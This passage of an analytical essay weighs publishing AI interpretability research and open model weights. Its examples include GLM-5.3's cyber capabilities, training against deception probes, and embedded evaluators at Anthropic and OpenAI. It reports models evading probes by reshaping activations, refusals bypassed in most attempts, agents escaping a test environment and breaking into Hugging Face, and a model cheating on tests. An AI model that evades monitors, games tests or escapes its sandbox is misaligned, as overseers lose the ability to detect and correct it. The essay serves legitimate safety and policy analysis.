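Here f_i(t) is the strength of feature i at token t, d_i is its direction, and g_t is the push that training on the text would give the activation at that token. The product d_i · g_t measures how far the push goes in the feature's direction. If a token's push is (0.3, 0.2), a "maths" feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 2 scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A "pirate speech" feature with direction (0, 1) and strength 4 scores 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the pirate lesson is larger.

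Simply deleting the pirate part of the push fails, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing. Goodfire reports that other algorithms do work, and that it has reduced hallucinations by using a probe to reward a model during training. If this becomes a general way for models to learn more from less data, it will be the kind of advance Soares had in mind. Goodfire sells interpretability, and for now its essay describes an ambition with some early results.

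The field's attitude has changed more clearly than its results. In 2023, Nanda said it would be sad if interpretability researchers came to admire work mainly for making models better. Two years later, Potts urged the field to produce more such improvements. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys methods under the headings of alignment, capability and efficiency, and presents interpretability as a practical way to optimise models.

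The evidence that open interpretability research speeds up AI development is thin. It consists of a few designs inspired by interpretability and some corrections to training, with no measurement of how much time developers saved. Companies may also have made larger gains that they did not report, although keeping the published research secret would not have prevented those gains. The evidence about opinion is also thin, because it consists of five invited statements and some comments from 2023 rather than a survey.

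The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because the safety benefits are also hard to demonstrate. Potts could not name a clear success for interpretability in AI safety. When GPT-4o became too flattering, people noticed from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without studying its internals. Bushnaq would say that the benefits to safety and to AI development are both small because nobody can yet write anything like GPT-2 by hand. The conditions under which Soares recommended secrecy have therefore probably not arrived. The argument will need reconsidering if methods such as Goodfire's start to save developers large amounts of data or computing power.

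### Training a model to pass the test

Publication could also make a method less useful for safety. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking a test. If developers know how auditors look for deception, they may train their models until the auditors find nothing, and the models may still deceive in ways nobody thought to check. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggest keeping some safety tests in reserve.

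A developer could do this by adding a probe's score to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = task loss + β × s(h)

The task loss measures how badly the model does its task, s(h) is the probe's score for deception given the activation h, and β sets how much that score counts. Training can lower s(h) by making the model more honest, or by changing how the model represents deception so that the probe no longer detects it. The developer can't tell from the probe which has happened.

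Some people in AI safety therefore think developers should never use internals in training. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, disagrees. Developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and internals might show whether a model did the right thing for the right reason. Nanda is less worried about training with a fixed probe, because researchers can probably train a new one afterwards that works. Retraining the probe every 100 steps is more worrying to Nanda because it may push the model towards activations that no probe can read. Nanda presents these as guesses that need testing.

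Goodfire's work on hallucinations has had encouraging results. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can't earn a reward just by rearranging its own activations. After billions of tokens of training, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model, which surprised the company. Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability methods for training and another for testing. That seems sensible, but it works only if training against the first set doesn't also weaken the second. A commenter on Nanda's post expected companies to adopt any useful technique without waiting to find out, unless someone had already shown that it hides bad behaviour.

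Secrecy offers limited protection here, because a company can train against a method its own staff invented. Publishing the method lets every other company train against it too.

Models might also learn about interpretability methods from papers in their training data. Barez and colleagues suggest that a capable model could spread a computation over many components or mix its information so researchers can't separate it. They warn of an arms race with no clear end. Hobbhahn and Chan note that developers could filter out such papers, but expect some to get through. To evade a probe, though, a model would have to control its own activations as well as know about the probe. In tests with the Jacobian lens, Qwen had moderate success at holding a concept in mind when asked, which suggests that models can control their activations to a limited extent.

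### What secrecy would cost

A method that nobody outside the company can examine may fail without anyone noticing. Outsiders found faults in natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens only because Anthropic had published both methods. Keeping a method secret might prevent models from learning to evade it, but it would also give users less reason to believe that the method works.

A trusted group could do some of this checking, as Nanda's team did when it received the Jacobian lens before publication. But a small group will try fewer models and think of fewer objections than the public. A better compromise is to publish the method but keep some uses of it private. For example, a company could release its code for training probes while withholding the probes and test prompts it uses to audit its next model. Other people could then test the method, and developers would find it harder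 to train against the audit.

Open weights make this easier, because outsiders can train new probes after the release. The developer can't have trained the model against those probes, so they provide a fresh test even if the method is public. The new probes would still fail if earlier training had made the model's activations hard for any probe to read.

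## The objection that inspection requires releasing dangerous capabilities

Outsiders can train new probes on a released model because they have its weights. Other people have the same weights and can use them for anything the model is able to do. This is the basis of an objection to releasing weights at all:

1. Inspecting a model without restrictions requires its weights.
2. The weights contain every capability of the model, including those its safeguards normally block.
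3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. For some models, the harm that release makes possible outweighs the value of unrestricted inspection.
5. Developers should therefore keep those models' weights private.

Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute. A company can let outsiders study a private model, but it decides who they are and what they may do. Training a model to refuse a request hides a capability without removing it. The disagreement is over premise 4 and which models it covers. Premise 4 is a weak reason to withhold the smallest Olmicro model, which has 275 million weights, and a much stronger reason to withhold a model that can break into computers.

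### What a permanent decision changes

A developer can delay publishing a model but can't take it back once it's published. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. It makes waiting valuable, but only under certain conditions.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 8% chance that a model would do serious harm if released. The release is worth 10 to the public, and the harm would cost 100. Releasing it immediately is worth, on average,

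10 − 0.08 × 100 = 2

The developer could instead spend some time testing, which lowers the benefit of a later release from 10 to 9, and publish only if the tests find no danger. With perfect tests, the average value is

0.92 × 9 = 8.28

If the tests miss half of the dangerous models, it is

0.92 × 9 + 0.04 × (9 − 100) = 4.64

Even mediocre tests are therefore worth waiting for. But if the developer would publish regardless of the results, waiting is worth only 9 − 8 = 1, less than releasing immediately. The delay could then help only if others used the time to protect themselves.

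Once a dangerous model is public, it can't be recalled, and declining to study it doesn't make anyone safer because attackers already have it.

### GLM-5.3 before its release

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings during that time. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying weights.

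Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the cyber capability as "emergent" and says that it developed faster than the company expected. "Emergent" slightly overstates how unplanned the capability was, because Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. The company had not planned how much the model would also improve at turning flaws into attacks.

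Z.ai's own results show the difference between the two skills. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the best closed models in the comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so 54.4% is the model's average progress toward a working attack, not its success rate.

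Z.ai had built three layers of protection. The first screened requests before they reached the model, the second checked the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and the third was training the model to refuse. According to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, the company said openly that only the refusal training would still work after release, and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model.

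Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) records that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the licence follows the permissive MIT text almost word for word but adds a condition for businesses that host the model for others.

### What outside testers found

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis Anthropic published on September 29, reports that a September 17 assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 completed a full attack in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, an April model that Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find a previously unknown browser flaw,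 and confirmed in an isolated environment that an attack using it would work.

In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, and add that defenders can use these capabilities too.

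Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers and governments come to see open ones as reckless, so there is reason to look for confirmation of its findings. There is plenty of confirmation on capability, including from CAISI, which has no models to sell, and from Z.ai itself, which had reported that GLM-5.3's exploitation scores more than doubled. Japan's AI Safety Institute found a similar jump in the model's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks and break its instructions during tests, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

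The finding about safeguards shows only that GLM-5.3's refusals were weak, which matters for people who download the model and never alter it. Refusals as reliable as Claude's would have lowered the bypass rate, but attackers could still have removed them by retraining the model. The comparison with Claude mostly illustrates the advantage of keeping a model on the developer's own servers.

Z.ai seems not to have answered Anthropic's findings directly. When 证券时报 reported them the next day, it included the company's August description of its three layers. The newspaper also noted that 100 security firms had already connected GLM models to their products, and cybersecurity was the first specialised market in which GLM-5.3 earned money at scale. Z.ai therefore has a commercial interest in presenting the model's hacking ability as a benefit to defenders.

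In August, before Anthropic's researchers had recorded 50 complete attacks by GLM-5.3, it was reasonable to think the alarm might be exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a July test as a sign of this. The American and British institutes had tested another open model, Kimi K3, and it did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models did so in 20 on average.

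The comparison also offers only limited reassurance. CAISI explains that testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public versions keep them on. Baptista and Chen report that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, so an attacker without special access can't use it. An open model can therefore trail the closed ones and still be the best hacking model a criminal can get.

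All of this concerns what attackers could do. It doesn't establish how much damage anyone has done with GLM-5.3, or how many flaws defenders have repaired because of it. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Premise 4 compares harm with benefit, but there is no reliable figure for either in the case of GLM-5.3.

### Whether the two-week delay helped

The delay was better than nothing, but it was short. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after that model's release. For GLM-5.3, CAISI published its findings 20 days after the weights came out and Anthropic published 32 days after, too late to affect the decision to release them. If Z.ai had given CAISI the model on August 14 and waited for the result, the assessment could have been a test like the one in the example above.

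Vetted partners did examine the model before release, and Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But Z.ai had announced the length of the delay at the start, so the delay looks more like a notice period than a review that could have stopped the release. It is unclear what result would have led the company to withhold the weights.

A notice period is useful if defenders can act on it. Anthropic's comparable programme, Project Glasswing, gave trusted defenders Mythos Preview months before attackers had anything similar, and the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. Defenders with a good model can find many flaws in two weeks, but that is rarely enough time for software makers to fix them and for everybody to install the fixes.

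### What the release offers interpretability

So far, outside findings about GLM-5.3 mostly concern its behaviour. Testers could have learned much of this through an interface if Z.ai had switched off its outer two layers for them. With the weights, they could test the model itself without asking Z.ai.

The most promising feature of the release for interpretability is that GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model. According to Z.ai, every improvement came from post-training, in which developers teach a finished base model particular skills. Both sets of weights are public, so a researcher could run the same security task through each model, subtract one set of activations from the other, and look for what changed as the model learned to build attacks. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a similar subtraction to reveal words that models were hiding.

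Such a study might show whether the model represents "this is an attack" differently from "this is a security exercise". If so, companies that host GLM-5.3 could use a probe to catch attackers among their customers. Nobody could do this research on a model that is bad at attacks, because it would have little relevant activity to study.

The model's size makes this difficult. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and the smallest practical version takes 217 gigabytes, by Cornelißen's account. That works out at

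217 × 8 / 753 ≈ 2.3 bits per weight

where the full-precision version uses 16. Findings from such a heavily compressed copy may not hold for the original, as the censorship that returned in a compressed R1-1776 suggests.

Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month and lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. These figures suggest that most people wanted to run the model, but they are a poor guide to research, since one person can download a model many times and a study of its activations produces no new version. It is still easier to explain how GLM-5.3 could help interpretability research than to show that it has, and interpretability alone would be a weak case for releasing it. The case is considerably stronger when it includes the model's usefulness to defenders.

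### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI took a different approach a year earlier. Before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers played the role of attackers and tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

They retrained the model in two areas. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats, let the model browse the web, and rewarded it for doing well on the tasks. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

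The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, it was perhaps slightly more capable in biology but not far ahead. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release.

This test answers premise 2 much better than a test of refusals. If the weights contain every capability, a developer should measure what someone could get out of them, not whether the released version refuses. Tse and colleagues recommend the same, and say that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. The GLM-5.3 model card reports scores for the model as Z.ai trained it, but none from a comparable test after hostile retraining.

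Worst-case tests can underestimate what a model could later be trained to do. OpenAI's researchers had more computing power and skill than most attackers, but they tested the model before release, and attackers have years to work on it afterwards. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, and more than doubled its exploitation score without changing the base model. Few worst-case tests would have predicted so large a gain. GLM-5.2 was already public under an MIT licence, so another well-funded group could, in principle, have done something similar.

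A company that wants to publish its model also has a reason not to push the test too hard, so outside testers would make the result more convincing. But the approach has a great advantage for researchers, because a model that passes is released in full for them to study.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to make the weights themselves safer by removing dangerous texts from the training data. Someone who downloads the model and removes its refusals then can't get that information from it, because the model never learned it.

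In their review, Tse and colleagues call filtering training data one of the most durable defences available. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted hostile retraining far better than models that developers had tried to fix afterwards, and did equally well on unrelated tasks. Filtering can also take little computing power. Casper and colleagues describe a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of what was needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Some people worked on both the filter and the review, so the praise isn't entirely independent.

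Filtering doesn't work equally well for everything:

- It works best for whole areas of science or engineering. Several studies reduced what models knew about biological risks.
- It works poorly for narrow scientific topics, and for general tendencies such as producing insults.
- It failed in one version that OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss.
- It can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool.

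Hacking is a particularly difficult case, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A model that had never read about security flaws would be bad at repairing them. GLM-5.3 learned to exploit flaws mainly through practice during post-training, so filtering the earlier training texts might not have prevented this. Z.ai could have left out the practice tasks, but it wanted a model that could find flaws.

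Filtering leaves researchers nearly everything to study. They cannot examine how a model stores the missing knowledge or test safeguards meant to protect it, but this does not affect most questions in the field, from drug names to political censorship. A more experimental approach is to train selected capabilities into separate modules and withhold those modules from the release. Developers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

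The alternative is to leave the knowledge in and make the safeguards hard to remove, which has gone badly. Tse and colleagues report that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone methods for making a model forget, and so has editing a few directions in its activations. Success would also hinder inspection, a problem its supporters seldom mention. AuditBench and steering both depend on modifying a model, so a model that resisted every modification would rule out some of the best experiments.

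### Staged release and the three zones

In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few people first, then gradually to more. At each stage, it can watch for unexpected uses and decide whether to continue. Early researchers may see only the model's outputs, or may get full access under supervision. If the release reaches its final stage, open researchers get the same weights they would have had in an immediate release, but later.

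Tse and colleagues fit these methods into a larger scheme. Five of its eight contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai, which helped write it about three months after releasing GLM-5.3. They sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards:

| Zone | What happens to the weights | What outsiders can study |
|---|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable risk | The developer publishes them | Everything in the weights |
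| Yellow: tolerable risk if safeguards are in place | The developer releases them in stages or to approved users, or offers only an interface while it decides | Whatever the current stage allows |
| Red: unacceptable risk | The developer suspends or postpones the release | Published results, and whatever the developer shows to auditors |

To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can cope with the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year and acceptable later, once software makers have fixed the flaws it can find.

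The scheme is stricter about open weights than about hosted models. Under it, a developer should judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could modify it to do, and set a lower threshold for calling it dangerous, because no filters or account checks will restrict its users. An open model qualifies as green only if even its altered versions are acceptably safe. These are good rules, and GLM-5.3 would have had trouble meeting the last one.

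The yellow zone is the weak point. Its safeguards include approved users and staged access, and both end when the developer publishes the weights. Staged access can reveal that a model belongs in the green zone or give defenders time, but it can't make the published weights safer. Tse and colleagues illustrate staged release with GLM-5.3, relying on Z.ai's own announcement, and don't say which zone the model belonged in.

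The scheme also gives no numbers. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. A developer that wants to publish makes this judgement itself, unless a government or outside auditor has a say.

### Studying only weaker models

A popular compromise would keep the most capable models private and let the community study open models that are well behind the frontier. The way the field already works gives this some support, since many interpretability methods carry over from small models to large ones, and researchers often choose old models even when newer ones are free. Tse and colleagues also recommend only light measures for releases well below the frontier.

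The trouble is that "behind the frontier" describes a model's rank, while the danger depends on what it can do. Suppose that closed models first reach some dangerous ability at time T, and that open models follow after a lag of L months. Open models then reach the same ability at

T_open = T + L

The lag between closed and open-weight models delays the danger but doesn't remove it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by the end of August anyone could download a model that did nearly as well on ExploitBench. In July, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the compromise now delays the danger for less time than it did a year ago.

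A rule based on capability would be better. The community could study any model that, even after hostile retraining, stays below a set level of danger in areas such as hacking and biology. This rule would have allowed gpt-oss but would probably have counted against GLM-5.3, even though GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models. The permitted level could rise as defences improve.

Such a rule would still prevent researchers from directly studying how a model plans an attack, or whether a monitor detects one, because the permitted models would not be good enough at attacking. The rule also binds only those who accept it. If one company published a more capable model, everyone would have access to it, and researchers would no longer have a safety reason to avoid studying it.

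### The political dispute

By August 2026, the argument was no longer mainly among researchers. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3. That month, companies published a letter defending open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the opposing view. The US government considered a ban but decided against it.

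Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI charge for access to closed models, and free rivals of similar quality force their prices down. OpenAI's interests are mixed because it also publishes the open-weight gpt-oss models. On the open-weight side, companies that build on the models avoid those prices, hosting firms earn money by running them, and chipmakers sell to everyone involved. Nvidia, which announced an Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, gains when more organisations run models on their own machines. These interests don't make either side wrong, but a company's claim that its own business model is the safe one is weak evidence that it is.

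Advocates of open weights have one very good example. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation, but leading American models refused because of their safeguards. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios, so an open model helped to clear up harm that a closed one had caused. Still, the example supports giving security teams a capable model with few refusals, which a closed developer could also do for organisations it trusts. With open weights, though, Hugging Face didn't have to wait for anyone's approval.

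The commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further, arguing that governments should prepare for a world where everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". On this view, governments should work on better computer security instead of guardrails and export bans.

This is probably right about the long run, at least for hacking, but delay can still help. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws before comparable models became public, and GLM-5.3 can no longer exploit the ones they repaired in that time. The argument also depends on there being a defence to strengthen. People can patch software much faster than they can prepare for a new disease, so the case for keeping a model private would be far stronger if it gave real help with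 biological weapons.

An American ban would also have restricted the wrong people. Z.ai is a Chinese company, and copies of its weights are already on computers around the world. If the US government had forbidden Americans to download them, universities and security firms would have obeyed, but criminals would have had little reason to. If it had forbidden American companies to publish weights, the community would have kept studying Qwen, Kimi and GLM but lost Olmo, Gemma and gpt-oss, which include the only fully open models of the six families. A ban can prevent harm only if it comes before the release and binds the company about to publish, which in August 2026 was Z.ai, based in Beijing.

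## Inspection without release: vetted access and who controls it

A developer can let chosen people study a model without publishing it, as Z.ai did with its security partners before it released GLM-5.3's weights. This could give the public much of what open inspection provides without giving attackers a copy. How much the public benefits depends on who picks the researchers, what they may see, and what they may disclose.

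### Structured access

Toby Shevlane called this approach "structured access" in 2022. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and decides what each person can do with it. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied the idea to outside research in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They reviewed published safety studies and interviewed researchers, and found that a lack of access often held the work back, although different kinds of research needed very different access. They recommended research interfaces that give each project only the access it needs.

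A minimum-access rule is good for security but awkward for interpretability, because researchers often don't know in advance what access they will need. Nanda's team, for example, noticed unexpected Chinese tokens in Qwen only while trying out the Jacobian lens, and then needed to steer the model to find out whether the tokens mattered. Under a strict version of the rule, the team would have had to apply again.

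### White-box experiments at a distance

The National Deep Inference Fabric already runs researchers' experiments on open-weight models and sends back only the results. A company could offer the same service for a closed model, using software to check beforehand that each experiment contains only permitted operations. The main obstacle is that companies may not allow it.

Companies have one good technical reason to hesitate. A researcher who can set activations freely and read the exact results can copy the weights. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying an activation h by a table of weights W:

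y = Wh

If the researcher sets h to (1, 0, 0, …), the result y is the first column of W. Setting h to (0, 1, 0, …) gives the second column. With a hidden size of 4,096, the researcher can copy a square table of 16.8 million weights in 4,096 runs. Real models rescale h first, which complicates the copying but doesn't prevent it. Solaiman and colleagues warn that attackers can steal information about a model even through ordinary interfaces.

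A simple defence is to limit how much data can leave the server. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If each project could take out 1 gigabyte, it would leave with at most 0.05% of that amount. Many useful results are much smaller:

| Result, for a hidden size of 4,096 | Size at two bytes per number |
|---|---|
| A linear probe | 8 kilobytes |
| A Jacobian lens for one layer | 34 megabytes |
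| An SAE with 256,000 features | 4.2 gigabytes |

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) would have to stay on the server, where the researcher could still use it. Groups could pool what they take off the server, so the developer would also need to know who they are.

A harder problem is that the developer runs the server. It can see what researchers are looking for before they publish, and researchers have to trust that it is running the model it says it is. They could partly check this by comparing the server's answers with those of the public product. With a downloaded copy, they wouldn't need to check, because they would be running the model themselves.

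### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the arrangements that companies announced in late 2026, outsiders work with the model inside the company instead of sending experiments to it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access".

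The six-member team gets company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says some of the relevant information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it shows this information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and conclusions.

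Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, took part in the earlier debates about publishing interpretability research. Transluce is a non-profit research lab.

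| Assessor | What it will study | What it will have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | How to monitor and correct training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Outputs from checkpoints, records of training and tests |
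| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models with their unedited written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts |

Goodfire's agreement clearly includes white-box access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description, in which Goodfire's interpretability researchers "analyze model internals". Apollo and METR can work with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, but they could run a checkpoint and read its answers without looking at activations. Transluce may use some of its own tools, though its terms guarantee it access to the models' written reasoning but not to their activations.

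Goodfire's work is also the least like an outside inspection. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence. Still, Goodfire has the weakest duty of any assessor to report its findings to the public, even though it has the best view of OpenAI's internals.

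### Who sets the terms

OpenAI chose the four organisations and has further control over the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which gives the terms in unusual detail, says that OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access during the six-week pilot. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will study at least one.

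The terms do protect Transluce in some ways. It takes no payment, keeps editorial control and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. This gives people other than OpenAI's managers full access to the findings, but doesn't extend that access to the public.

Apollo Research's six-person team has four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to delay publication, but it can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

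Several safety researchers told NPR that this falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce agrees with the critics' main point and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

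Even limited access can reveal risks that outsiders can't find by downloading a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the cause lay much earlier in development than the final version that outside testers usually receive. Open weights would not have prevented the break-in, because developers publish them only once a model is finished.

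### What METR's redacted assessment gave the public

On November 5, METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use between August 12 and October 29. The study contains little about access to activations, but it is a good test of what the public learns when outsiders see a company's secrets.

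METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Readers can see some of the evidence:

| Public estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of a general benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
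| The same index, with other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

These figures alone are consistent with either almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. METR had better evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) especially regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue.

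Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is serious, and it also led Nate Soares to recommend private research in 2023. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and a reader can't tell which reason applies to a particular missing figure.

The public still learned more about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's August risk report said the work was much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR used data in that version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's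 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Work on downloaded weights could not have produced that finding, because it concerns how the company does research.

The study also shows where Anthropic kept control. The company dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR criticised the redactions, but acknowledged that doing so could affect its future access to companies, which is a bad position for an examiner.

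METR had worked under similar limits for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies showed METR their most capable internal models, then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, thinks this arrangement is a poor basis for safety rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Auditors normally check claims against an agreed standard, but none exists here, and the field can't develop one if it sees only the verdicts of a few insiders. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, likewise stressed that tests should be repeatable, but outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis of the redacted data.

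### The argument from power

Some supporters of open weights would object to these arrangements even if every assessor did excellent work. Their objection is about who has control:

1. The most capable AI models affect many people who have no say in how companies build them.
2. People affected by a technology should not depend on its makers to choose who examines it.
3. Under structured access, the makers choose.
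4. With open weights, anyone can examine the model without being chosen.
5. Developers should therefore publish the weights.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Ai2 argues for premise 2 because it believes the ability to understand AI "shouldn't be locked up in a few hands", and it worries that a few companies will otherwise set the field's technical direction. Ai2 is hardly neutral, but that doesn't affect whether the principle is sound.

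A small calculation shows why choosing the examiner matters. Suppose five groups could do an assessment, and each has a 20% chance of being the kind that would overlook a certain serious fault. A random draw picks such a group one time in five. A company that knew the groups well and wanted a lenient one could find it whenever at least one existed, which has a probability of

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

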